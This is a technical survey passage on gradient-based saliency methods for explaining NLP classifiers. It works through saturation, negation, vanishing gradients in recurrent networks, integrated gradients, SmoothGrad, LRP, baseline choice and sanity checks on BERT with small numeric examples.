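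Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) built this example from a single ReLU in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It is plausible for text because reviewers repeat themselves. If a review condemns a film five times, the repetition makes it easy to classify but may also make it one of the hardest to explain with a derivative.

A ReLU can also cause the opposite error. In a second example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the output is y = max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the gradient are both zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the gradient is 1 and the score is 10.01, about a thousand times the output. Two almost identical inputs can therefore get very different saliency maps. The constant −10 accounts for the gap between the score and the output, but the map doesn't show it because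 it scores only inputs.

### The distance between words

An embedding can move by a tiny amount, but a writer can only delete a word or replace it with another. If e_v and e_w are the embeddings of the old and new words, the gradient at the old word gives a first-order estimate of the effect of the swap:

S(with w) − S(with v) ≈ (e_w − e_v) · ∇S.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate, with the loss in place of the class score, to find substitutions that fool a classifier. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the exact calculation needs a forward pass for each swap. For a text of 200 words and a vocabulary of 30,000, that would be about six million passes.

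The gradient estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between the two words. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding has "good" at 1 and "bad" at −1, and the output is S = tanh(2x). At "good", S is 0.96 and its slope is 0.14. The distance to "bad" is 2, so the estimated drop is 0.28. The true drop is 1.93, because S falls to −0.96. The gradient therefore greatly underestimates the effect of a swap that reverses the sentence's meaning.

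Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that standard training doesn't constrain a model to stay close to linear over such distances. A user of a finished model may have no way to check whether it is close to linear.

In the example, no word has the embedding x = 0, which is halfway between "good" and "bad". The model still returns an output there, but it was not trained on such inputs, so there is little reason to trust the result. The plain gradient mostly avoids this problem because it is computed only at the word's actual embedding, but several of the corrections evaluate the model at intermediate points.

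### Negation

Let g = 1 stand for the presence of "good" and n = 1 for the presence of "not", and suppose that

S = g(1 − 2n).

"Good" alone gives S = 1, and "not good" gives S = −1. The derivative with respect to g is 1 − 2n, which is 1 without "not" and −1 with it. So the sign of the score for "good" depends on whether "not" is present.

For "not good", gradient times input gives −1 to "good" and −2 to "not", a total of −3 for an output of −1. The network has learned both words correctly, but a reader who sees "good" marked as negative might conclude that it learned that word wrongly. A first-order map leaves out the second derivative, here −2, which is the rate at which the slope for "good" changes as "not" comes in. Some later methods for generative models compute second-derivative terms.

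### Long chains in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the gradient for an early word contains one derivative for every later word:

∂S/∂x_t = ∂S/∂h_T × (∂h_T/∂h_{T−1}) × … × (∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t) × ∂h_t/∂x_t,

where x_t is the embedding of word t, h_t is the hidden state after it, and T is the last position. These derivatives are matrices, but single numbers show the effect. Factors below 1 make the gradient vanish, and factors above 1 inflate it. At 1.1 per step, it grows 117-fold over 50 steps. Either way, the word's position can affect its score more than its meaning does.

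A network can retain information about a word even when the gradient with respect to that word vanishes. Consider a unit with the update h_t = tanh(3h_{t−1}). It settles at about 0.995 if an early word makes it positive and about −0.995 if the word makes it negative, so it preserves the sign indefinitely. But tanh is almost flat at those values, so each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.03, and after five steps less than a ten-millionth of it remains. The simple recurrent network may have retained "I hate the movie" in a similar way, although Li and colleagues did not inspect the network to check.

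LSTMs reduce the problem without removing it. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that over long distances the derivative for each step comes down to roughly

o × (1 − tanh²(c)) × f,

where o is the output gate, c is the memory cell and f is the forget gate, which controls how much of the old memory survives. None of the three factors can exceed 1, so the product shrinks with distance.

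They tested this on artificial sequences of 100 time steps, each with 100 features. The sequences were random noise except for a block of features whose values they raised for one class and lowered for the other, so they knew which features a good saliency map should highlight. With the block in the middle of the sequence, an LSTM classified 98.6% of cases correctly, but the overlap between its saliency map and the block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the block at the end, accuracy was 100% and the overlap was 0.019.

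The middle block gives the strongest evidence that the map was wrong, because the LSTM was clearly using a signal that its map missed. The early block also had an overlap of 0.000, but it is weaker evidence because accuracy was only 53.4%, close to guessing. The LSTM had hardly learned to use the signal there, so a blank map may have been accurate. The sequences were also much longer than most sentences, and the paper includes no experiments on text.

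Ismail and colleagues improved the maps by redesigning the LSTM so that each step can draw directly on all earlier inputs, which gives the gradient a shorter route. The overlap for the middle block rose to 0.124. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the experiment with an ordinary LSTM and removed the bias towards late steps by changing the training. Both methods produce a new network, so neither can be used to explain one that is already in use. In a transformer, attention connects distant words within a single layer, so the length of the gradient's route depends on the number of layers, not on the distance between words.

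### Deleting the unimportant words

In these examples, the model used words that the map missed. A map can also look strange because it accurately reflects a model that behaves strangely. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found many such cases using input reduction, which scores every word by gradient times input, deletes the lowest-scoring word, and rescores the shortened text until any further deletion would change the model's prediction. To find the shortest possible texts, they also let the search delete other low-scoring words.

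Feng and colleagues applied it to three models from 2017 that read text with LSTMs. One answered questions about paragraphs in the SQuAD data set. Another decided whether the second sentence of a pair from the SNLI data set follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The third answered questions about images in the VQA data set. The researchers shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, first sentence or image intact.

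On average, 2.27 words remained for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third. In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence increased from 0.78 to 0.91.

People did much worse with the shortened texts than with the originals. Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the shortened versions to another. They also showed workers two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one from random deletion, and asked which they preferred.

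| Task | Human score, original | Human score, shortened | Preferred to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where they measure the overlap between the given and correct answers. In most rows, workers liked the shortened texts about as much as random ones.

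Using the gradient to select words for deletion gave the same words as an exhaustive search that removed each word in turn, so a bad approximation does not seem to explain the result. For these models, gradient times input was a good guide to which word mattered least, although it can fail in principle.

In one example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph gave the practice grounds of both teams. "Broncos" had the lowest score, so Feng and colleagues removed it first. Without it, a reader could not tell which team the question was about, but the model still answered "Stanford University" with about the same confidence. The low score was correct, since the model did not need the word. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to the model's overconfidence, because nothing in training had taught it to lower its confidence when a question has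 no clear answer.

The experiment also shows that a single map gives little information about how the model behaves on a slightly different text. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although the procedure had deleted only the lowest-scoring word in between. The scores came from actually removing words, so a more accurate gradient would not have prevented this reversal. Reading a heatmap as a set of weights in a sum is misleading when the model combines words in other ways.

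It also does not follow that the model answered the full question because of "did". A one-word question is unlike anything in the training data, and the model could still choose an answer from the whole paragraph. Feng and colleagues compare the shortened texts to adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a model fail, and do not offer them as explanations.

To fix this, they trained the models further, rewarding uncertainty on the shortened texts. Accuracy on normal examples barely changed, and the average length after reduction rose from 2.27 words to 4.97 on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", which a person can partly understand. Training on randomly shortened texts did not produce this improvement.

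### Integrated gradients

The best-known correction to the score itself is aimed at saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, which stands for absent information, to the actual input. If x is the input and x′ the baseline, the score for input number i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

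where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For text, each number in an embedding gets a score, and adding them up gives the score for the word.

The example of the two damning words shows how it works. With a baseline of a = b = 0, both inputs equal α at each point on the path, so S = min(1, 2α). Both derivatives are 1 in the first half of the path, where S is rising, and 0 in the second half, where S is flat. Each derivative therefore averages 0.5, and multiplying by the difference of 1 between input and baseline gives each word 0.5. The plain gradient is taken only at the end of the path, where S is flat, so it gives each word 0.

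The two scores add up to 1, the difference between S at the input and S at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that it holds for almost any network. A program has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check the approximation. With five equal steps, each word in the example gets 0.4, and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 101 steps, each gets 0.495. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so the method needs tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a plain gradient.

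They tried it on a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. "How many" scored high for numeric questions, as expected. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" the network also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. A developer would want to know about that shortcut, but the paper does not describe a test that would confirm it, such as changing the name.

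Integrated gradients do not solve the problem of interaction. For "not good", with a baseline of zero, the slope for "good" is 1 − 2α, which averages 0, and the slope for "not" is −2α, which averages −1. The resulting scores, 0 for "good" and −1 for "not", add up correctly, but "good" appears irrelevant even though the phrase would mean nothing without it. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar case. If S is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, their method gives all the credit to the first, whereas averaging over the possible orders of adding the inputs gives each of them half. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective and acknowledge that their method does not address interactions.

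They could find no experiment that reliably separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model, so they chose the method by listing properties that a good score should have. They also argued that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight path always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four replacements, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods under a different set of conditions. Such proofs show that the scores are consistent with the chosen conditions, but only tests on a particular network can show whether the scores are faithful to it.

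### Paths that stay near real words

Most points on a straight path between two embeddings correspond to no word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes closer to real words. Starting from the word, the method picks an anchor among its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, adjusts the anchor so that every coordinate moves steadily towards the baseline, and repeats from there. On one data set of film reviews, this reduced the average distance from the path to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229 in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In tests that removed or kept the highest-scoring words, the new scores did better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and data set.

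The improvement may have come more from the baseline than from the path. Sanyal and Ren used the padding token, which fills out short texts to a standard length, as their baseline. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, repeated the comparison with the mask token instead, and the straight path generally did better. He takes this as evidence against the idea that the gaps between words are an important source of error.

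Enguehard objects to the usual path for a different reason. It changes all the words at once, so the points along it can amount to a sentence with a quite different meaning. His method changes one word at a time, from the mask token to the actual word, and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. The method did better than ordinary integrated gradients on most of his tests, but it needs a separate path for every word. Scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT took about five days on one Nvidia T4 processor.

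Most of that expense looks unnecessary. By Enguehard's own completeness result, the scores within one word add up to

S(full text) − S(text with that word masked).

This is the word's occlusion score, which takes one extra forward pass to compute. Apart from rounding and a final rescaling, the long calculation gives the same ranking as occlusion, so it fails in the same way. With "tedious" held in place, S stays at 1 along the whole path for "dull", so both negative words score zero again. The match with occlusion also makes the good test results less surprising, because the tests mask words and measure the change in output.

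### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, tried to correct a different fault, the speckled look of gradient maps for images. They added noise to a photograph, too little for a person to notice, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply while the network's classification stayed correct. If the gradient fluctuates that much, its value at one exact point may mean very little. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps of many noisy copies:

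M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise),

where M is the ordinary gradient map and each of the n copies gets fresh random noise. A standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best for their network, and beyond about 50 copies they saw little further improvement. Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass.

SmoothGrad judged its results by eye on about 200 images, which is evidence that the smoothed maps look plausible. The paper acknowledges that nobody can tell in advance whether the speckles accurately show how the network classifies images. If the network does rely on scattered pixels, smoothing hides that.

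*AdaptGrad* (2024) raises a further objection that some of the noisy copies fall outside the range of valid pixel values, which adds its own noise to the map, in a proportion as high as 12.6%. The problem is worse with text, because random noise almost never turns one word's embedding into another's, so practically every copy is an invalid input. Moderate noise does not help with saturation either. At a = b = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each input brings their sum below 1 in only about 2 of every 10,000 copies, so the averaged gradient stays close to zero.

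### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network, dividing it at each unit among that unit's inputs. In the basic rule, each input gets a share in proportion to its value times its weight. If a unit passes back a score of 8 and these products are 3 and 1 for its two inputs, the inputs receive 6 and 2. A full map takes about as much computation as a backward pass, but someone has to choose and program a rule for every type of layer.

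The scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) depend on how it treats a unit's constant term. If the constant receives a share of the relevance like any other input, LRP reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor. This form of LRP therefore has the same problem with saturation and gives both damning words a score of zero.

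If the rule leaves the constant out and divides everything among the real inputs, the scores for the words add up to the output. But then they can depend on how someone happened to build the network, as Sundararajan and colleagues object. Take two small networks whose inputs are never negative:

f = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) and g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂).

The two networks give the same output for every such input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1. In f, the inputs contribute 3 and −1, a total of 2, so LRP assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. In g, the inner unit contributes 2 and x₂ contributes −1, so LRP assigns 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because they use only the slopes of the overall function. The difference between the LRP maps is an error if the goal is to explain the function, but if the goal is to explain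 the mechanism, it may be right for two networks that compute the same answer differently to get different maps.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input backward through the network. In the saturation example with a reference of zero, the sum a + b rises by 2 while S rises by only 1, so each unit of input gets half a unit of credit and each word scores 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, but DeepLIFT needs only a single backward pass, plus a forward pass for the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same objection to DeepLIFT as to LRP, and, as with integrated gradients, someone has to choose the reference.

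### What counts as an absent word

A black picture is a reasonable baseline for an image because it is a valid input that shows nothing, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros for every word, though they admitted that this is not a valid input to a text network. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. They also advised choosing a baseline with a class score near zero. A two-class sentiment classifier cannot meet that condition for both classes, because their probabilities always add up to 1.

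The choice of baseline can determine the result. Enguehard points out that the padding token's embedding, often all zeros, is not trained and could by chance lie close to a meaningful word. Suppose that in the saturation example it lay at a = 1 and b = 0, the position of a damning word. S would already be 1 at the baseline and stay there along the whole path, so integrated gradients would give both words zero. He prefers the mask token because models such as BERT learn to treat it as a stand-in for any word. In his experiments, ordinary integrated gradients improved greatly when he switched from the padding token to the mask token.

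Madsen and colleagues extended this argument in 2026 to Steerling-8B, a generative model they trained to fill in masked tokens. Its training masks anything from almost none to almost all of the tokens in a passage, so the model learns to treat a mask as a position with no information. They compute integrated gradients using masked tokens as the baseline. Models that predict the next token, which include most large language models, are not trained with masks. Zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs for these models, so a change in output may reflect only their response to that unfamiliarity.

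The argument is convincing for the two ends of the path but weaker for the middle. Madsen and colleagues describe the path as running through states on which they trained the model. But in training, each position holds either a mask or a token, never a mixture such as 70% of one and 30% of the other. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern a separate part of the model that represents concepts, so they do not test whether the word scores are better. For BERT, even the starting point is doubtful, because training masks only about 15% of tokens and a fully masked sentence is far from anything in the training data.

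GPT-2, a next-token model from 2019, has no mask token, and Enguehard uses padding instead for such models. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest first deciding what to measure differences against, and sometimes using several references. For DNA sequences, which are also made of discrete symbols, they shuffled each sequence many times and averaged the scores over the shuffled versions. A shuffled sentence would consist of real words, but it would still contain "dull" and "tedious", so the scores would reflect word order far more than word choice.

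## Tests of whether the map depends on what the model learned, from 2017

An edge detector is a filter that marks where brightness changes sharply in an image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that its output can look strikingly like a saliency map of the same photograph, even though it uses no neural network or training. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet largely copy the photograph, and any other map that outlines a bird might do the same.

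One test is to change what the network has learned, keep the input the same and compute the map again. A map that stays the same cannot explain anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in two ways, by randomising the weights and by shuffling the training labels.

### Random weights

In the first test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that recognised handwritten digits or items of clothing.

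At each step they compared the new map with the original. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. For photographs they added the structural similarity index, which compares two maps patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. When they compared real maps with random noise, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

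The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues found that its map for a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray was practically indistinguishable from its map for the same network with random weights.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, and the absolute values of the scores kept a high rank correlation with the original ones. But the correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The sizes of the scores therefore came largely from the photograph, and a heat map that shows only absolute values leaves out the signs, which depended on what the network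 had learned.

### Shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained each network until it got more than 95% of these labels right, which it could do only by memorising them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. In their example, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps would explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

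| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Digit still highlighted |

### Why multiplying by the input keeps its outline

Handwritten digits show the effect most clearly because their background is black, which the network receives as zeros. Take a row of five pixels that crosses one pen stroke, and compare a trained network's gradient with a random one:

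| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained gradient | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Trained gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Random gradient | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Random gradient times input | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.2 | 0 |

The two gradients have little in common, but both products are zero everywhere except on the stroke, so any gradient would give a map in the shape of the digit.

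The plain gradient can trace the input too. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that sums the ReLU outputs of a single convolutional layer. Suppose an untrained filter with weights 1 and −2 slides along a row of pixels with values 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1. Its outputs are −5, −5, 3, −1 and −1, and the ReLU sets all but the 3 to zero. The derivatives of the sum are 1 for the third pixel, −2 for the fourth and 0 for the rest, which marks the edge exactly. In the deeper networks they tested, the gradient still changed with the weights, so this effect did not dominate there.

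### What a sentence has in place of an outline

A sentence has no black background, but its embeddings can differ in length, and gradient times input includes that length. Suppose the gradient at each token is pure noise, made up of independent values with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The dot product with the embedding e then has mean zero and standard deviation

σ‖e‖.

A token whose embedding is twice as long therefore tends to get a score twice as large, positive or negative, from a gradient that contains no information. Oyama and colleagues found that more informative words have longer embeddings in word2vec. In a model with a similar pattern, a map made from noise could favour informative words and look sensible.

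The effect is much weaker than in images, though. A black pixel always scores zero, but a token whose embedding is half as long as another's would still get the larger absolute score about 30% of the time, if the noise follows a normal distribution. The effect also depends heavily on how the 768 products are combined into one score. Adding up their absolute values, so that positive and negative ones don't cancel, would average out the noise and leave a clear pattern of embedding sizes.

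### The checks on BERT

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran both tests on a BERT model they had trained to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 data set. They used integrated gradients, with and without the final multiplication by the difference between input and baseline, and summed each token's signed values. They randomised the weights from the classifier down through BERT's 12 layers, with ten random trials at each stage. They compared the maps using rank correlation, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns of scores and 0 for unrelated ones.

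The median cosine similarity and rank correlation were close to zero for both versions, and the maps already differed after the first stage. With photographs, however, the multiplied version had kept about twice as much structural similarity as the other. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to summing over embedding dimensions, which lets positive and negative products cancel. Maps from a model trained on shuffled labels also looked different from the originals.

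The evidence is thin, however, because the detailed results are for one sentence, "it is such a fantastic movie", and the averages cover only ten sentences. The rank correlations also varied more than they had for images, as expected with so few tokens. Correlations between random orderings of seven tokens have a standard deviation of about 0.41.

A larger experiment from the same year suggests the opposite. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and three related models on 1,000 texts from each of four data sets. They scored tokens by the L2 norm, which has no sign. To compare two maps, they listed the top quarter of tokens in each and divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. If two lists of five tokens share four, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%. Two lists that each contained a random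 quarter of a long text's tokens would overlap by about 14%.

One test compared each trained model with two others. The first was also trained, differed only in the random starting weights of its final layers, and gave the same prediction as the original for 88% to 98% of texts. The second had random, untrained final layers. A good method should give similar maps for the two trained models and a different map for the one with untrained layers.

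| Method | Overlap, two trained models | Overlap, trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only KernelSHAP, which replaces many combinations of tokens and estimates each token's effect on the output, clearly distinguished the trained model from the untrained one. Training the final layers did not change the overlap for the gradient norm.

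This result is limited because Zafar and colleagues did not change the encoder, the large pretrained network below the final layers. If the encoder's hidden states are much more sensitive to one token than to another, that token will tend to have a longer gradient whatever the final layers do. The map may then reflect what the encoder learned from general text and very little of what the classifier learned about sentiment. That is still a serious fault for a developer who wants to know why the model answered "negative".

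The two studies are probably compatible. Random final layers can reverse the direction in which a token pushes the output without changing how strongly it does so. This would explain why the maps changed for Kokhlikyan and colleagues, who kept the signs, but stayed much the same for Zafar and colleagues, who used lengths. The image tests had shown the same difference between signed and unsigned maps.

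Zafar and colleagues also deleted tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed. For the untrained BERT model on SST-2, this required deleting 42% of tokens in gradient-norm order and 49% in random order. An untrained classifier still computes its answer from the input, so a good explanation of that answer should beat random order, though they count this advantage as a failure. The result does show that beating random deletion does not prove that a map reflects training.

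Occlusion can also fail the weight test, depending on how it removes a word. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) examined a version that replaces each word with BERT's guesses and averages the outputs. In "a good stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.98, so the replacement is nearly always the same word and the score for "stepping" is close to zero. Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights three times, and the score stayed close to zero. Deleting the word avoids this problem.

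Random networks are also a useful control for other methods of explaining language models, such as sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into features that researchers try to name. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that the usual automated measures could make these features look meaningful even when the transformer had random weights.

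### Maps that ought to stay the same

A saliency method can work perfectly and still produce similar maps for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and the random network may respond to it too, so the two maps can agree.

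The tests used tasks in which the correct map would look different. In one, a network was trained to recognise which pictures of digits were missing their bottom half. In another, each input was two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The guided backpropagation map of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while that of a random network highlighted both. Guided backpropagation therefore passed these tests, as did the plain gradient.

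Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that a failed test applies to a particular combination of method, network and task, and does not prove that the method ignores weights in general. This is fair, but it does not make guided backpropagation safe to use, because a developer usually doesn't know in advance what the correct map looks like and so cannot tell whether the method works on their task. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists of maps they judged by eye.

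The same caution applies to short texts. A map that highlights "fantastic" in "it is such a fantastic movie" would look right whether the model relies on that word or the method tends to give unusual words high scores.

Randomising a layer sometimes hardly changes what a network computes. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) randomised one layer of ResNet-34, an image network in which skip connections carry values past each group of layers. The class scores before and after were still strongly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. Transformers also add each layer's output to a running sum, so randomising one layer may leave much of the computation intact. Anyone running the test on a language model should therefore check how far its outputs have changed before concluding that the map is unfaithful.

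Regions with large activations also tend to remain important after the weights above them are randomised. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of activations of equal size, one at least ten times as strong as the other, that feed into a unit with random weights. By their formula, if the strong group adds a positive amount, the chance that the weak group adds more is at most about 3%.

### Adding a constant to every input

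A year before the weight test, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed the opposite kind of test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They changed the numbers that represent the input without changing what the network computes, so the map should stay the same. For example, one program may store black as 0 and white as 1, while another stores them as −1 and 0.

For a linear model, the class score is S = w · x + b. Suppose one adds a fixed vector m to every input and changes the constant to b − w · m. The new score is

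w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b,

which is the old score. The gradient is w in both models. But gradient times input changes from wᵢxᵢ to wᵢ(xᵢ + mᵢ) for each input i. With w = (3, 1) and a shift of −1, the numbers are:

| | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Constant | 0 | 4 |
| Class score | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 and 2 | 0 and 1 |

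The first input ranks higher in the original model and lower in the shifted one, although the two models always give the same output. In a deeper network, the constants in the first layer can cancel the shift in the same way, so the layers above it are unaffected.

Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this with a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps before and after the shift, but gradient times input did not. The maps from integrated gradients changed when the baseline was all zeros but not when it was a black image, because black shifts along with the other pixels. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the maps for gradient times input and for integrated gradients with either baseline.

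One can build the same case for BERT, which adds a position embedding to each word embedding. Adding a vector m to every word embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves all the sums, and so all the outputs, unchanged. Suppose a word has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, −0.5), so that its score is 1.5. With m = (0, 4), the embedding becomes (2, 5) and the score becomes −0.5, so the word now appears to oppose the prediction it previously supported.

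Both scores are calculated correctly. Each compares the word with a vector of zeros, and the shift changes how the model processes that vector. A mask token's embedding would shift with the others, so scores that use it as the baseline would not change. The gradient norm does not change either, although it did badly in Zafar and colleagues' test with untrained final layers.

### What a method proves by passing

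A method that fails any of these tests, on a task where the correct map should have changed, cannot explain what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey stress that a method can pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests and still be uninformative. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the model's weights and give each word a random score. Its maps would change completely with the weights, so it would pass both tests, but the scores would not show which words mattered to the model.

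Binder and colleagues proved that unrelated noise gets close to the best possible result when the structural similarity index is the measure. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good result to noise. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they also replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking from random weights. Blurring produces unnatural images, which weakens this comparison, but Binder and colleagues reasonably conclude that the weight test should be used to pass or fail methods, not to rank them.

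*Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the weight test on convolutional networks and a vision transformer. When all the convolutional and linear layers were randomized, the plain gradient was again among the methods whose maps changed most, but the paper warns that this change does not make the method faithful.

A saliency map that is sensitive to the model's weights can still be deliberately deceptive. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) made BERT models' gradients misleading while leaving 99% of sentiment predictions and 98% of inference predictions unchanged.

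Even an accurate gradient can pass all of these tests and still miss the words the model uses. In the saturated review, "dull" and "tedious" both have a gradient of zero. Randomizing the model's weights would almost certainly change those scores, so the method would pass even though its original map was wrong. To detect that error, a researcher has to know which words the model uses, for instance by planting a shortcut in its training data.

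## Tests against words known to matter, 2016 to 2022

Bastings and colleagues applied four common methods to the same BERT model and the same sentence from a film review. The methods disagreed about the word "eastwood", which scored highest by gradient norm, lowest by gradient times input and in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

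Nobody knows which words an ordinary trained network used, so researchers cannot directly check whether a saliency map is correct. They have instead compared maps with something they could measure or construct, such as the effect of deleting words, the words that people highlight, the grammar of a sentence, or tokens planted in the training data.

### Deleting the highest-scoring words

A deletion test removes words in order of their scores and measures how quickly the model's accuracy falls. If the scores are faithful, removing the few highest-scoring words should lower accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

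*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* used such a test in 2016 to compare layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with the squared gradient norm. The model was a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics with 80.2% accuracy. For the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 tokens, the researchers scored each word's importance for the post's true topic, then replaced up to 50 words per post with zero vectors.

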